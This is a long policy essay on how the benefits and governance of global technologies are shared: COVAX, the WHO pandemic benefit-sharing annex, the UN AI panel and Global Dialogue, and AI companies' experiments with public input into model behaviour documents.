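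The estimate measures the effect of the doses rather than of COVAX itself, because without the scheme some countries would have bought vaccines themselves or received them directly from other governments. Many poor countries also keep unreliable records of deaths, so the underlying figures are uncertain. Even if the true effect was half as large, COVAX would still have saved more than a million lives.

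By the same estimates, COVAX supplied about a quarter of the doses in the 92 countries in 2021 but averted only 857,000 deaths there, 13% of all those averted by vaccines, probably in part because most of its doses came late in the year. More than two thirds of the deaths it averted were in 2022, after its target date for delivering everything.

Critics object mainly to the terms on which COVAX supplied doses. Nunes and colleagues conclude that it shared vaccines "but not decision‐making power or production knowledge". One of their examples is from Kilifi, a Kenyan town that hosted trials of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in 2020. Officials there resented helping to test a vaccine that Kenyans might be unable to get. COVAX also worked within existing patent rules, while some campaigners wanted governments to suspend patents so that more factories could make the vaccines. Drug company staff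 replied that firms would stop investing without patents. One of them added that Aspen, a South African company, had built a COVID-19 vaccine plant and received no orders in a year. This suggests factories also need guaranteed buyers.

The study draws on 109 documents and 23 interviews. None of the interviewees worked for a recipient government and only three were based in a lower-income country, so the study is better evidence of how COVAX's founders made decisions than of what recipient governments wanted. Brown and colleagues add that COVAX treated drug companies as partners without clear criteria for holding them accountable. A consultant interviewed by Nunes and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a company that breaks a supply contract does not get paid. But these contracts did not protect the people waiting for vaccines, who had not signed them.

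COVAX was much better than nothing, as its defenders say, but its critics are right that it did not keep its promise. Its founders promised every country a share of vaccines that they did not make and could not stop others from buying first. An AI company that promises to share its gains at least controls the product that generates them.

COVAX was short of money at first, but according to Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year end*, it had billions of dollars left over when it ended. Gavi set aside up to $1 billion to support vaccine manufacturing in Africa and planned a fund that could pay for vaccines at the start of the next pandemic. With such a fund, a future COVAX could sign contracts earlier, but it would still have to compete with richer buyers.

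### Vaccines in return for virus samples

WHO's members have since tried to replace reliance on goodwill with a binding rule. Their Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, includes a system called pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries that find a dangerous virus or bacterium would quickly share samples and genetic data, and manufacturers that use them would have to give something in return.

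During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices, as the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* explains. A company making 100 million doses a month would donate at least 10 million, offer up to another 10 million at affordable prices and sell the other 80 million as it liked.

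The 20% share would apply from the first batch. The world had used 11.2 billion COVID-19 doses by the end of March 2022. A fifth of that is more than 2.2 billion, which is more than COVAX ever delivered. But reaching that total would require every manufacturer to take part and provide the full 20%.

This bargain has a precedent in influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a system under which manufacturers sign contracts to supply vaccines or other benefits in return for influenza samples. The new agreement would extend this approach to other diseases.

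Samples give countries less bargaining power than they did in 2007, because a company can now design a vaccine from a genetic sequence without handling the virus. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's sequence online in January 2020, and anyone could use it. Some negotiators therefore argue that manufacturers will get the data anyway. Pakistan replied that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is plausible, but a company with a free copy of the sequence would have little reason to sign an agreement to share benefits.

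African governments want to close this gap by keeping control of the data. Under their "federated" model, samples and data would stay with countries or regional centres, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access to them. The European Union (EU) prefers a "hybrid" model that would build on existing laboratories and databases and allow several kinds of access. The African model gives poorer countries more to bargain with, but it could slow research in the first weeks of an outbreak.

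Negotiators have argued longest over contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to benefits from the start. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of mainly developing countries, told the November 2026 talks that countries did not want to rely on charity when the next pandemic came. It also reports that the EU opposes such contracts and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach".

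*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) found that both models include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries object to imposing the full terms on every user from the earliest stage of research, whether or not a product follows. They warn that this would burden small companies and push scientists to work around the system. One possible compromise is for the agreement to fix only minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. But WHO would then be bargaining with companies one at a time, perhaps during a pandemic, as COVAX did.

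A signed contract would bind the manufacturer, but a government could still ban exports, as India did. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, took no part in the final agreement. Countries that wanted companies to share their production methods got less than they asked for, because some rich countries insisted on protecting their industries' technology.

The benefit-sharing rules belong in an annex that WHO's members have not finished. The members missed their first deadline in May 2026 and extended it by a year. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and who should sit on its advisory group, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a deal, though its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access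 and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March 2027, before WHO's assembly meets in May. Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

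## Can governments speak for their people on AI at the United Nations?

Countries negotiating over virus samples want to turn a promise to share vaccines into a legal duty, and only governments can make law. For the same reason, many people look to governments to speak for their citizens on AI, especially at the United Nations (UN), where 193 countries each have a seat.

In March 2025 Indonesia's president signed a regulation that delays children's access to accounts on high-risk platforms until they are 16. The regulation made technology companies act, whereas they could have ignored Indonesian parents' answers if they had merely consulted them. The country's communications minister told a UN meeting in July 2026 that platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts in five months, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript.

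Governments also control things that AI companies need. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites US export controls, which limit who can buy the advanced chips used for frontier models. An elected government also has a better claim to represent people than the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, whom the public did not choose and cannot remove.

Equal seats give small countries a place they would not otherwise have. "We are not here to be a footnote," the minister from the Maldives told the same UN meeting. With one vote per country, each Maldivian has well over 2,000 times the voting weight of each Indian. That ratio is hard to defend, but allocating votes by population would give India and China more than a third of the total.

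Most countries have had little part in writing international rules on AI. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that only the rich countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) found a similar pattern in the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate it, but none of the 16 countries that had signed by July 2025 was from the Global Majority.

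Even with a UN seat, most governments have little control over frontier AI, because few of them have a leading developer on their territory. Malawi could ban or tax an American chatbot, but it could not order its developer to train it differently. Chesterman points out that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments committed to making their own digital laws comply with human rights law but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

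### The 40-member scientific panel

The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created both by consensus in August 2025. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their rules and excludes military uses of AI from their work.

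The resolution divides the choice of panel members between the UN's secretary-general and its member states. The secretary-general publishes an open call, considers the candidates, including any nominated by governments, and recommends 40 people. The General Assembly then appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The first panel drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

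This is how the 40 members divide by region, based on the countries listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

| Region | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12 | Germany (2), Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Latvia, Poland, Russia, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
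| East, South and South-East Asia | 8 | China (2), India, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Middle East | 4 | Iran, Israel, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| North America | 3 | United States (2), Canada |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |

Africa's share of the panel's 40 members is close to its share of the world's population, while Europe's is about three times its population share. India has as many members as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Only two members are from the United States, so the panel is still far less American than the governing bodies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

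The panel has much less power than the companies' directors and trustees. It writes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". For example, it could report that a type of model makes cyberattacks easier, but could not tell governments to ban it. Its members also serve in a personal capacity, so the Nigerian member has no duty to consult Nigerians, who have no way to recall the member.

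The United States objected to the panel before the panel had written anything. In February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on the 40 names and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The defeat had even less effect on the United States than its lost vote at the Global Fund, because the panel can't direct any American company or spend American money.

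Two countries abstained and 72 cast no vote. A country can lose its vote in the Assembly if it falls two years behind on its contributions, so even an equal vote depends partly on money. Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough of their arrears to get below that limit.

Ukraine, one of the two countries that abstained, questioned whether the Russian expert was independent, saying the expert helped run a leading state-owned bank. The rule that experts serve in a personal capacity can't settle that doubt, but disclosing interests at least lets other countries judge for themselves. The United Kingdom asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

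### Two days in Geneva

Governments, companies, charities and researchers attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs gave a figure of 4,200 at the close, which counts everyone who registered.

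The UN advertised the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with the claim that, for the first time, "every country has a seat at the table of AI" (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). This slightly exaggerates its novelty, since the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. India's minister exaggerated much more by calling the Dialogue "a deciding forum". Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) had explained beforehand that it is not a regulator and cannot make binding rules.

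The resolution does not provide for a vote or a negotiated declaration at the first Dialogue. Instead, the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, but countries need the capacity to use and shape it as well as access to it.
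- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

No government had to sign the summary, so it is weak evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty.

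The Dialogue therefore gave governments only a chance to speak, and some did not get one. On the second afternoon the chair closed the session for government speeches while delegations were still waiting, and apologised to them that time was short. The American representative had run out of time mid-sentence. If all 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes each, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours. Delegations could submit written statements, but these are a poor substitute for a small country's minister addressing a room that includes Microsoft's president.

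The second Dialogue could produce a firmer outcome. It will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to a later version of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution asks the co-chairs to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

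### What governments asked for

The table compares four statements from the Dialogue. Uruguay delivered the statement of the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is a statement on behalf of the EU's 27 members. The American and Mozambican positions come from the UN's transcript.

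| Speaker | Access | Rights | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Technology transfer, training, fair access to data and infrastructure, and voluntary funding | No mention of human rights, but safeguards against bias and discrimination | Human oversight and accountability, with help for countries to put them into practice |
| European Union | Widely accessible AI and an offer to share its experience of regulation | Human rights law as the basis for AI governance | Binding rules where the risk is too high, and independent scientific evidence |
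| United States | The spread of American AI to partner countries | No mention of human rights, but support for liberty and opposition to censorship | Voluntary cooperation between government and industry |
| Mozambique | Investment in internet connections, energy, education and local talent | Respect for human rights and human dignity | Transparency, accountability and cybersecurity |

Access to AI comes closest to being a shared goal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, identifies it as the one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. But the United States and the Group of 77 want different kinds of access. The United States is offering the kind that a hospital in Mozambique has when it rents an American model. The Group of 77 also wants Mozambique to be able to adapt such a model, regulate it and eventually build its own. American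 companies have an obvious commercial reason to prefer that Mozambique keep renting.

In its statement, the European Union agreed that AI should leave no one behind but did not pledge money or computing power to poorer countries. The United Kingdom was more specific, describing a programme that supports 13 AI laboratories and tools in more than 40 African languages. These projects are useful, but a donor can end them.

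On safety, the American representative argued that only voluntary cooperation can adapt fast enough, because industry knows where AI is heading and government does not. That reason is largely true, but it also supports legal requirements, since a government that can't check a company's account of its own model has a good reason to demand information by law. Poorer countries have a separate problem, which Indonesia's minister summed up as "capacity before compliance". They want help to build regulators before they take on obligations they cannot enforce.

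The Group of 77's statement omitted human rights, dignity and freedom. EJIL: Talk! notes that Japan and Türkiye omitted them too, and concludes that governments are divided over whether to base AI governance on human rights. Governments don't divide neatly by wealth or bloc. Uruguay, which delivered the Group of 77's statement, referred explicitly to human rights law in its own. India, Indonesia, Mozambique and Somalia, all members of the group, also endorsed human rights in their own statements.

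The group most likely needed wording that all its members and China could accept. The record does not show who objected, if anyone did. In any case, Uruguay's citizens were represented by a government that supported human rights law and a bloc that stayed silent on it, and Uruguay spoke for both. Sharing a constituency seat at the Global Fund has a similar drawback.

The Group of 77's statement also does not mention AI companies. The group complained that computing power and expertise are highly concentrated, but it addressed its requests to governments and UN agencies, not to the firms that have these resources. Mozambique was more direct and warned about "a handful of corporations". The group's statement does not mention children or civil society either, although the group insisted that states "must remain at the centre of this process".

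### New Delhi, Shanghai and Washington

The UN is one of several places where governments discuss AI, and in the others a host or a leading power has more control. A series of international AI summits began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety, but Chesterman writes that many people at the 2025 summit in France thought it resembled a trade show. The series has no fixed membership, so each host can influence who comes and what they discuss.

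India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasised how countries would share AI's benefits. Ministers and officials from dozens of countries took part. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) reports that India presented it as the first major AI summit in the Global South. Rwanda could dispute that claim because it hosted a summit with over 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries in April 2025. According to Okolo and Raji, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed that summit's declaration.

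A summit in a developing country can change the agenda without changing who holds power. At the summit in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Leaders were about to issue a statement of shared vision, but no summit statement could bind the United States without its consent.

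China wants a permanent organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and China offered to work out the arrangements with countries willing to join. Governments that join early could help write voting rules that later members may have to accept. China would have considerable influence as founder and host, whatever the formal voting rules. President Xi Jinping opened a conference and high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai in July 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian News' *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

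In September 2026, OpenAI proposed its own plan for international standards under US leadership. The plan has a practical advantage, because the US government has legal authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and could make them comply. But that government answers to American voters. US leadership could give those voters the democratic control over AI that Altman says he wants, but Indonesians would need their own share in setting the standards to have the same control. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest in proposing who should lead the writing of rules that would apply to it.

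Competition between these venues may help countries that have no frontier developers. Recipients at the Global Fund had most influence when donors disagreed, and a country that both the United States and China want as a partner can similarly ask for better terms. Thailand sent its prime minister to Shanghai and, in Geneva, offered itself to all sides as a testing ground for AI rules. But each country risks bargaining alone. Malawi's minister told the Dialogue that countries like his had to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind", and a country in that position can't easily hold out for a better offer.

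### Governments that nobody can vote out

A government's claim to speak for its people is weakest where citizens cannot choose their government. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, with roughly 72% of the world's people living in autocracies. If each government casts one vote on AI, unelected or unfairly elected governments could hold about half the votes.

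Mali's minister, for example, addressed the Dialogue on behalf of General Assimi Goïta, who took power after military coups in 2020 and 2021. The minister also claimed to speak for "the people of Mali". Many Malians would probably support the minister's request for AI that reflects African languages and cultures. But the minister also asked for a sovereign right to collect, store and analyse the country's data. A farmer might gain if a local company could use that data to forecast harvests, while a journalist might be safer if the general's government never had it. We can't tell from the speech which of them would agree with the minister.

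The problem becomes more serious when governments try to decide what AI systems aim at. Russia's deputy minister told the Dialogue that the country had trained models on "national values and our history and traditions" and would help others to respect their own "cultural codes". Developers in California impose their own assumptions on everyone else, and a locally trained model could correct for that. But a government that defines the nation's values can exclude those of its critics. Similarly, the Group of 77's demand for respect for national sovereignty could protect Malawi from rules written for Europe, but it could also protect a dictatorship from complaints about how it uses AI on its own people.

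Elections only partly protect minorities from being overlooked. A government can win every election while neglecting a group that makes up 3% of its voters, and one minister then speaks for the whole country in Geneva. One of the Dialogue's co-chairs pointed out that only a fraction of the world's 7,000 languages have the basic resources that AI needs. There are about 36 languages for every UN member, so most languages cannot be any government's first priority.

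American officials argue for keeping AI away from international bodies because authoritarian regimes might influence them. One told the UN that the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to such bodies, the Inquirer reports. This would be a strong objection to a world body with power over behaviour documents, but it is a weak one to the current panel and Dialogue, which can't instruct anyone. Keeping all the authority in Washington would not solve the problem of representation either, since people in Mali can't vote out the American government or their own.

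One possible remedy is to let others besides governments represent a country's people. The Global Fund has separate seats for charities and affected communities. Under an older method at the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, each member country sends four voting delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. They may vote against one another. On an AI body, a delegate for workers or for a minority could likewise vote against the government. But governments formally nominate all four delegates to the labour conference, and a state that controls its trade unions can usually control the workers' delegate too.

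### Campaigners and their own mandate

Many campaigners distrust AI companies and doubt that official meetings will restrain them. Before the Dialogue, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, argued in a joint statement that AI's current path has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation, published the statement. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that the coalitions blamed a handful of American and Chinese corporations, which they said control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

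The campaigners' criticism applies to China as well as the United States, unlike the Group of 77's statement. A bloc that speaks jointly with China is unlikely to name Chinese companies as part of the problem. Campaigners can also raise abuses that their own governments would rather not discuss. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 governments, released a statement with outside groups saying that the Dialogue's success depended on whether it stayed genuinely inclusive, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

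Okolo and Raji make a related criticism of international meetings, arguing that it is not enough to invite Global Majority countries to the sidelines or ask them to sign agreements that others have already drafted. The same criticism could be made of COVAX, which included recipient countries late.

Defenders of governments can reply that nobody elected the campaigners. Even a flawed election usually involves millions of voters, while a charity may answer only to a small board and the foundations that pay for it. More than 1,000 organisations attended the Dialogue, but that number doesn't show how many people they represent. Some have a better claim than others. A trade union whose members elect its leaders can fairly speak for those members, but a research institute in a capital city can't claim to speak for the poor just because it studies them.

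This reply is a good reason not to let campaigners outvote elected governments, but a poor reason to exclude them, because a group doesn't need a mandate to present evidence. If an algorithm wrongly cuts off people's welfare payments, a small charity can document the cases without claiming to represent the nation. The government that bought the algorithm may have strong reasons to keep quiet about them. Campaigners need a stronger mandate when they ask to help make decisions, such as how to divide money between countries.

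Even presenting evidence requires being able to attend. According to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), African delegates at the Dialogue complained that high visa refusal rates kept their experts out of international meetings, and proposed "AI passports" to let them travel. The General Assembly left travel support for people from developing countries to voluntary donations from governments, foundations and companies. Donors must disclose these donations publicly, but the resolution does not stop an AI company from paying for its critics' travel.

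## Can AI companies learn what the world wants by asking people directly?

An AI company can ask a farmer in Mali what a chatbot should do without asking the general who governs the country. OpenAI's leaders wanted to go further than asking. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and two co-founders wrote that the world's people should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" of AI. Bounds are limits that no user can lift, and defaults are what a model does until somebody tells it otherwise. They said they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this but planned to experiment.

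OpenAI and Anthropic have since run several experiments, most with about a thousand people. They have added a few of the public's suggestions to their rules, but company staff decided which ones.

### How a written rule reaches a model

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it to behave in particular ways. Public input could change the second stage by changing the document that describes how the model should behave. Suppose doctors have told a woman that her father is dying but haven't told him, and she asks a chatbot to help her write to the family. Following the developer's document, the chatbot might encourage her to tell him.

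Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses such a rule twice. First, the model drafts a reply, criticises it against the rule and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model on the revision. Then the model writes pairs of replies, an AI judge picks the one in each pair that fits the rule better, and further training rewards replies like those it picked. If the public persuaded Anthropic to reverse the rule, the judge would pick different replies, and the model should learn to leave the decision to the family.

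An older approach trains the model on human raters' choices between replies. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) prefer a written document because people can read it, cite it and argue with it, whereas raters' choices shape a model without anyone stating the values behind them.

Changing a rule's wording doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, though. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training can also teach a model habits that conflict with the Spec. People who won a change to a rule would still need to check whether the model followed it, and OpenAI has published test scenarios that could help them.

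### A thousand Americans in 2023

Days after the 2023 statement, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals from 113 countries applied, and one grant went to Rappler, a Philippine news organisation. The grants produced prototypes rather than rules for ChatGPT. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a team to build on the prototypes.

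The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, ran a separate exercise with OpenAI in June 2023. Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans who matched the population's demographics ranked and suggested priorities for making AI safe, according to the nonprofit's *AI Risk Prioritization*. They wanted regulation, and they cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. A company can't meet that demand by editing a behaviour document. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them, which left it free to reject them.

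Anthropic worked with the same nonprofit on Collective Constitutional AI, which it published that October. About 1,000 Americans cast more than 38,000 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, then trained one small model on it and another on a constitution that Anthropic had written. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public one placed more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

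The model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable as the other model and showed less social bias on a standard test. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the result as a step towards more democratic alignment.

But the method avoided the hardest disagreements. The voters fell into two broad camps, and the researchers kept only statements that were popular with both. They rejected a statement that put the common good above individual rights, as well as one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore took neither side, although a model sometimes has to choose between them.

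All the participants in this exercise were American. Anthropic took one idea from it when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, adding a principle that encouraged respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's study in 19 countries

OpenAI went beyond the United States in 2025, recruiting about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Chile and Japan (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people, leaving an average of about 37 participants for each of the other 18 countries. Participants could explain their answers in their native language but had to be able to read English, so a Malawian who reads only Chichewa could not have taken part.

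Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks. If it counts pairs of replies, as OpenAI's reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec's wording.

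The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an AI system each turned them into proposed amendments. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

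OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping a veto. A participant who ranks replies to one political question sees a single conversation, while the company has to consider whether the same permission would let a campaign manipulate millions of voters. But it could have explained that concern to the participants and asked them again.

A more serious limit is that OpenAI was less willing to adopt changes to rules with more authority. The public was therefore most likely to change defaults that users could already override, and least likely to change the bounds that nobody can override. Defaults still matter a great deal because many people never change the settings, but the 2023 statement said the public should decide both defaults and bounds.

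### Global Dialogues and AI stand-ins

The Collective Intelligence Project, which is not an AI developer, runs the broadest regular effort to ask people directly. Its Global Dialogues survey people online every other month, and seven rounds had reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. In these rounds, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only about 34% trusted AI companies, so their trust in chatbots doesn't mean they wanted the chatbots' makers in charge.

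One round's sample of 1,000 participants from about 70 countries probably over-represents people who already use AI, although the Collective Intelligence Project describes it as representative. The index reports that 67% use AI for emotional support at least once a month. More than two billion people don't use the internet, so for that figure to hold worldwide, about nine in ten internet users would have to use AI for emotional support that often.

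That round included an average of about 14 people per country. If a minority makes up 3% of a country's population, a random group of 14 has about a two in three chance of including none of its members. A developer can use the Dialogues to see broad differences between regions, but not to learn what a small community in Senegal wants.

The index lists no change that an AI company made in response. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's own review of 2025, warns that "private defaults become global rules" and that people have little practical influence over them.

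One experiment tried to make participation cheaper by having AI agents speak for people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

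Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having an agent better than dealing with the single system. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

Agents could also help when a decision depends on information too dangerous to publish, a problem that defenders of company trustees raise. A company could show secret test results to a thousand people's agents without showing the people themselves. But those people would have to trust agents whose reasoning they couldn't fully check, running on a system the company might control.

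The agents didn't represent everyone equally well either. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, agents had more influence over the budget when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents built on Claude also gained more influence than those built on the other four models, while agents built on Mistral gained less. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore gain a larger say without having more supporters.

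### The values models already reflect

If nobody consults the public, a model still picks up values from its training data and from the people who train it. Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put questions from international opinion surveys to an Anthropic model. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to respond as someone from another country changed its answers, sometimes towards a stereotype, and translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to the views of that language's speakers.

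*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models with survey results from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models which country to represent improved the match for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories, so users who know to do this can correct some of the bias, but not everywhere.

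Developers have since replaced all of these models, but more recent evidence suggests that choosing between models doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. Anthis and colleagues add that agents given different political positions tend to drift back towards the model's own views as they debate. If a company used such agents to find out what the world wants, the results might partly reflect its own model's views.

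These studies show whose answers a model resembles, but they don't show whose interests it serves. A model could match the average Kenyan on every survey question and still give poor advice in Swahili. A country's average opinion also doesn't settle what a model should say to people there who disagree with that opinion.

### Two countries and one default

Even with better samples, AI companies would still have to decide how to combine people's answers. In the case of the dying father, suppose the model's default must either encourage his daughter to tell him or leave the choice to the family. In Country A, 60% of the 90 million adults want the model to encourage telling him. In Country B, 90% of the 10 million adults want it to leave the choice to the family.

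| Method | Default | Adults under a default they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | Encourage telling him, by 55 million to 45 million | 45 million |
| One vote per country | A tie, so the developer's existing default stays | 45 million or 55 million, depending on that default |
| A separate default for each country | Encourage telling him in A, leave it to the family in B | 37 million |

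If each person gets one vote, country A can overrule a near-consensus in country B. If each country gets one vote, a person in B has nine times the weight of a person in A, and the two countries tie, which leaves the decision to whoever wrote the first draft. Requiring a majority in both countries would also leave the decision to the drafter. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers handled divided opinion similarly, by leaving out statements on which people were split.

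Separate defaults reduce the number of people who get a default they oppose by only eight million. In A, 36 million people still disagree with theirs, more than three times B's whole adult population. A setting that each user could change would help more of them, but it wouldn't help the father, who has the most at stake and isn't using the chatbot.

Local variation is also dangerous when a majority wants to silence a minority. If most people in B wanted the model to refuse to discuss a banned religion, a local default would satisfy them but harm the religion's followers. Some rules would therefore have to apply everywhere, and choosing them again raises the question of how to count votes. In the same 2023 statement, OpenAI suggested that an international AI agency should let individual countries define what an AI may say, which would give B's government the power to enforce the ban.

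Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement in the document. They would mark a rule as "contested" if informed people still disagreed about values and were divided along social group lines. The document would then give the main and minority versions equal standing and record who supported each. A developer could have the model explain both views, use the minority version in some places, or refer the matter to a human. Anyone could also check the record to see whether one group kept losing.

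Their proposal treats commitments based on human rights as settled from the start. That protects the banned religion's followers, but somebody still has to decide which commitments qualify, and governments at the UN disagree about how much weight to give human rights in AI policy.

### Who approves the current documents

According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec, and staff from teams such as research, safety, policy and legal approve the final version. Members of the public can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes since 2024, but they have no vote on the result.

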